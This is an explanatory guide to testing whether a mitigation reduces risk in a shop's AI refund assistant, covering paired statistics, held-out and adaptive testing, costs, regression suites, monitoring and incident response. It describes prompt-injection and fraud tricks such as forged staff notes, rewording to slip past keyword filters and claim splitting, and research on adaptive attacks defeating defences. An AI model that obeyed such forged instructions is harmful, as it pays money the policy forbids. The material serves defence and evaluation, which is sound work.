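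The EU has postponed these high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, and that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, because the list doesn't include ordinary customer service. If the shop used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would normally be high-risk. If the shop adapted a purchased assistant for this purpose, it would also take on the builder's duties. The leaked address falls under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, regardless of the assistant's status under the AI Act. The shop is responsible for its customers' data and must generally report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering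 it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

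## Testing whether a mitigation has reduced the risk

Suppose the refund assistant sometimes pays refunds that the policy forbids, for example when a customer forges a note from the staff. The shop adds a filter, a second model that reads each refund request and blocks the ones that look dishonest. To find out whether the filter works, the shop runs the assistant on the same 300 test conversations with and without it.

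### The same cases, before and after

Everything except the filter has to stay the same, including the policy documents, the order records, the model and the grader. If the shop rewrote the system prompt in the same week, it couldn't tell which change had helped. Last month's results are a poor baseline because other things may have changed since then. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that routes 93 percent of tickets correctly on Monday and 71 percent on Wednesday because the provider has updated the model without notice. The shop can avoid this problem by alternating between runs with and without the filter on the same day.

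Each conversation also needs several runs, because the same test can pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). The shop could run each conversation five times with each version and count it as failed if the assistant pays a forbidden refund in any of the five. The shop should also include the conversations that passed before. If it retested only the failures, some would pass by luck, and it would miss any new failures the filter caused.

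The results might look like this (the figures are made up).

| | Passed with the filter | Failed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without the filter | 266 | 4 |
| Failed without the filter | 22 | 8 |

Failures fall from 30 to 12. The filter fixes 22 conversations, but 4 that used to pass now fail. One possible reason is that the scaffold signals to the model when a request has passed the filter, and the model then checks the policy less carefully. An employee should read all four conversations.

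McNemar's exact test shows whether luck could explain the improvement. It ignores the 274 conversations with the same result both times and uses only the 26 that changed. If the filter made no difference overall, each of those would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600 + 14,950) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.0005

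The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in the 26 tosses. Luck alone would produce such a split about once in 1,900 comparisons. The reduction is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 points.

Comparing the versions case by case gets more information from the same tests. If the shop treated the results as two unrelated groups of 300, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.004. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that across 40 model comparisons, paired comparison typically needed less than half as many questions as a common unpaired formula would require.

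A test set can still be too small to show that a mitigation works. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 cases. A new method fixes 8 of them and breaks 1, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. With five fixes and no breaks, the p-value would be 0.06. So if fewer than six cases change, the result can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold, however good the mitigation is.

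### What the result implies about other conversations

The p-value of 0.0005 is strong evidence that the filter helps on these 300 conversations. Whether it helps as much on next month's conversations depends on where the 300 came from. In *New Report* (2026), NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. NIST found that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

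Kotawala's calculations likewise treat the test questions as a random sample from a wider population. The shop's conversations probably aren't a random sample, because its testers wrote many of them as variations on a few tricks. Suppose the 26 changed conversations come from only six tricks, and the filter helps with five of them and does worse on the sixth. Counting tricks instead of conversations gives a p-value of 0.22, which is weak evidence that the filter would help with a seventh. Kotawala found a milder version of this problem on a public leaderboard. The benchmark was too small to reliably separate 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs of models, or 6 of 9 once the calculation allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

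### Cases the team has not seen

The shop's engineers read the 30 failures before they designed the filter, so they may have fixed those conversations without fixing the underlying weakness. If many of the failures contained the words "staff note", a filter that blocked those words would do very well on the test, but a customer who wrote "message from the manager" would still get her money. This can happen without any cheating if the engineers keep adjusting the filter until the score improves.

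The shop can guard against this by setting aside some conversations, called held-out cases, before work on the fix starts. If failures fall from 30 to 12 on the familiar conversations but only from 10 to 9 on 100 held-out ones, most of the improvement is limited to the familiar ones. The shop should keep all versions of one trick in the same set, or the held-out cases will be too easy. It also has to replace held-out cases once the engineers have read them. NIST applies the same principle in an evaluation programme that it announced in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, model developers can't see the test data.

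Held-out cases still resemble the old ones because the same people wrote them at the same time. The shop also needs new scenarios for the same hazard, such as a customer forging an email from the courier or splitting one large claim into several small ones over a week.

Even new scenarios are too easy a test of protection against deliberate attacks if their writers don't know about the filter. A real attacker whose message fails will try another. Adaptive testing imitates this by letting testers study the defence and adjust their attacks. Defences that look strong against fixed attacks often fail such tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the most successful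 fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average on one small model, compared with 41.8 percent for the most successful adaptive attack.

Designs such as CaMeL, which restrict what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks, may hold up better. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that nobody yet knows whether they would withstand a strong adaptive attack, and proposes a test in which the attacker knows the defence's rules. The shop could run a similar test by explaining the filter to two testers and giving them two days to get a forbidden refund. Their report should state how long they tried, because a defence that survives that long might still fail under a longer attack.

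### What the mitigation costs

A filter that blocked every request would prevent every wrong refund, so the shop also runs both versions on 200 conversations with honest customers who are owed a refund. These figures are made up too.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers paid | 184 | 171 |
| Honest customers sent to an employee | 12 | 20 |
| Honest customers refused | 4 | 9 |
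| Typical time to reply | 6 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Computing cost per conversation | 4 cents | 7 cents |

Suppose the filter caused 6 new refusals and prevented 1. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.125, which doesn't show that the filter is harmless to honest customers. If nearly all of the shop's 2,000 monthly requests are honest, an increase of 2.5 percentage points would mean about 50 more wrongly refused customers a month. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from none to about 100.

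The harm from these refusals could outweigh the benefit. If the assistant pays 40 wrong refunds a month and the filter prevents 60 percent of them, as it did in the test, the shop saves 24 × $60 = $1,440. The 50 honest customers lose $3,000. Both amounts would appear as savings in the shop's accounts, so the filter would look even better there than it did in the test. Before releasing the filter, the shop should test more honest conversations and try sending suspicious requests to an employee instead of refusing them.

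Such losses can be large. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections, tested the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter called PIGuard. Without the filter, fixed attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, and the agent completed 89.5 percent of its ordinary tasks. With it, fixed attacks never succeeded, but the agent completed only 54.4 percent of the tasks, a drop of more than a third. Newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, more often than fixed attacks had without the filter, so a substantial risk remained.

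A mitigation doesn't always make a system less useful. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on its own failures. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, attack success fell from 27.1 to 5.6 percent, while completion of ordinary tasks rose from 25 to 43.8 percent. But the bank has only 16 ordinary tasks, so the model completed only three more than before. Even if it still completed every task it had completed before training, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. The results are better evidence that usefulness didn't fall sharply than that it improved.

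The same paper combines safety and usefulness into one score by adding the percentage of tasks completed under attack to the percentage of attacks that fail. The untrained model scores 102, two points more than an agent that does nothing, which would score 100 because it would complete no tasks and obey no attacks. The shop should keep the two figures separate and decide in advance how much usefulness it will give up for safety.

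Delay and expense mostly affect harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. *AgentSentry* (2026) is a defence that checks an agent's behaviour as it works. On tasks with no attack, it increased the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens, because it had to run its checks before it could establish that nothing was wrong. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, however, that a defence sometimes looks fast because it blocks too much, and a refusal takes less time than a completed task. The shop should therefore compare reply times only for customers who got the right result.

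Researchers often don't report a mitigation's drawbacks. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports that most papers on defences for agents' memory measure only whether attacks succeed. No paper it reviewed gives all three of the loss of accuracy, the extra tokens used and the share of harmless memories wrongly blocked.

A mitigation can also move a risk to another component. The filter in the table raises the number of honest customers sent to an employee from 12 to 20, and an employee with a longer queue may approve requests without reading them. If the assistant can also issue gift vouchers and the filter checks only refund requests, dishonest customers may start asking for vouchers. The before-and-after test should therefore count all the money and data that leave the shop, whichever component releases them.

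### Keeping the tests

When the shop is satisfied with the filter, it keeps the tests as a regression suite, which it reruns after every change to check that old problems haven't returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a pass rate of nearly 100 percent for such a suite, so that any drop is a sign that something has broken. Harder tests, which the system still often fails, belong in a separate set and can move into the suite once the system passes them reliably. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures a good start.

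Small changes to a system prompt can make an AI system perform worse. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make its replies shorter. Together with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made the assistant's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's test suite was too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality. The company now plans to run a broader set of tests for every change to a system prompt and to release changes gradually.

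Detecting a drop that small takes many cases. Kotawala's formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting it can be written as

number of cases = 7.84 × (c − d²) / d²

where c is the share of cases whose result changes and d is the drop. If 10 percent of results change and the pass rate falls by 3 points, the shop needs about 860 cases. For a 10-point drop in a single scenario, Bhardwaj calculates that a tester needs about 100 runs. Fifty scenarios would then take 5,000 runs, which at $5 to $15 each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A short refund conversation is much cheaper. At 7 cents each, 5,000 would cost $350.

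To save money, Bhardwaj suggests stopping a test as soon as the results are clear, which cut the number of runs by 78 percent in his experiments. His tests can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail", so a team knows when it needs more runs and doesn't mistake a lack of evidence for a pass. The shop could run 50 conversations after each small edit and the whole suite before each release. It should also run a few conversations every day, in case the provider changes the model without notice.

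A regression suite covers only known hazards. Some changes create new ones, so the shop has to revisit its list of risks.

| Change | Rerun the suite? | Start a new risk analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | Yes | Only if it changes what the assistant may do |
| New version of the model | Yes, all of it | If the model gains an ability, such as reading images |
| New refund policy in the document store | Yes, with new expected results | If it creates a new kind of refund or exception |
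| New tool, such as gift vouchers | Yes | Yes |
| Sales in another country | Yes, with new languages | Yes, because the customers and laws differ |
| An incident that no listed risk covers | Yes | Yes |

### Whether monitoring should come first

Some failures will get through no matter what the shop tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that builders should treat such failures as a normal part of running the system. They think the main barrier to trustworthy deployment is a lack of monitoring, which better models won't fix. They base their proposed monitoring on endpoint detection and response, in which security teams watch an organisation's computers continuously and follow a set procedure when something goes wrong.

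They argue that each alternative to monitoring has a gap. Red teaming happens only occasionally and covers only the attacks that testers thought of. Guardrails examine single inputs, outputs or actions, so they can miss a failure that develops across several components. Training can make a model safer but never perfect. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs and can connect events in different components.

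Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of threat and the records that would help detect each one. Their example of behaviour changing over time is a legal assistant whose document index fills up with outdated cases after a faulty update. Nobody notices because nobody tracks the index's version. The refund shop could have the same problem with last year's policy, and logging the policy's version with every refund would reveal it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends also recording the details of each tool call, the approvals people gave and the model's version. Such records can create a risk too, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a travel assistant whose logs store customers' card numbers as plain text.

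The paper states a position and includes no experiment, so it doesn't show that monitored systems have fewer or smaller losses. It also excludes faults in ordinary software, so a shop that followed it closely might watch for injected instructions and overlook the overnight database update that causes repeated refunds.

The case for preventing failures before release is strongest where the harm is permanent. If the shop's assistant emails a customer's address to a stranger, an alarm can alert the shop, but the shop can't get the address back. Anthropic also argues that teams without tests find problems only after users complain, and that fixing one problem then often creates another.

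Monitoring is more useful for losses that build up. The shop's assistant normally pays out about $4,000 a day in refunds. If a trick spread online on a Saturday, dishonest customers could take up to $50,000 by Monday. A rule that suspended automatic refunds once the day's total reached $8,000 would limit the weekend's loss to $16,000, even if no one understood the trick. The rule would not help honest customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses, because refusals lower the total. An employee has to reread a random sample of refusals every month to find those mistakes.

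Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code shows that neither testing nor monitoring is dependable alone. The company's tests didn't at first reproduce the problems users described. It began investigating user reports in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't reverse the last of three harmful changes until April 20. Zhang and colleagues are right that testing can't replace monitoring, but their evidence doesn't establish that monitoring is the main barrier. A shop should have both before its assistant pays anyone, and should rely mainly on prevention for harms it can't undo.

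### From an incident to a new test

*AIR* (2026) applies the usual stages of incident response to AI agents: detecting the incident, containing it, recovering, and adding a guardrail to prevent a repeat. Suppose the shop's nightly ledger check finds that the assistant refunded the same headphones twice.

1. To contain the problem, the shop requires an employee to approve every refund until it knows the cause. It also saves the logs before anything overwrites them.
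2. To recover, it searches the ledger for other repeated refunds and corrects the order records. If the assistant's memory contains a false statement about the order, someone deletes it, since the assistant might otherwise repeat the mistake after the repair.
3. An engineer uses the logs to rebuild the situation in the test copy. The unrepaired assistant should fail this new test at least some of the time. If it never does, the test has left out part of the cause.
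4. The engineer repairs the payment software, runs the new test again and then runs the whole suite.

The shop also writes a matching case in which the customer really is owed a second refund. A tester who isn't working on the repair writes a few more variations and keeps them as held-out cases.

The incident also helps the shop estimate how often repeated refunds happen. Its list of risks says "sometimes", a guess that means at least once a year. If the search of the ledger finds nine in the past three months, the shop should change the entry to "often" and check whether its other guesses were also too low.
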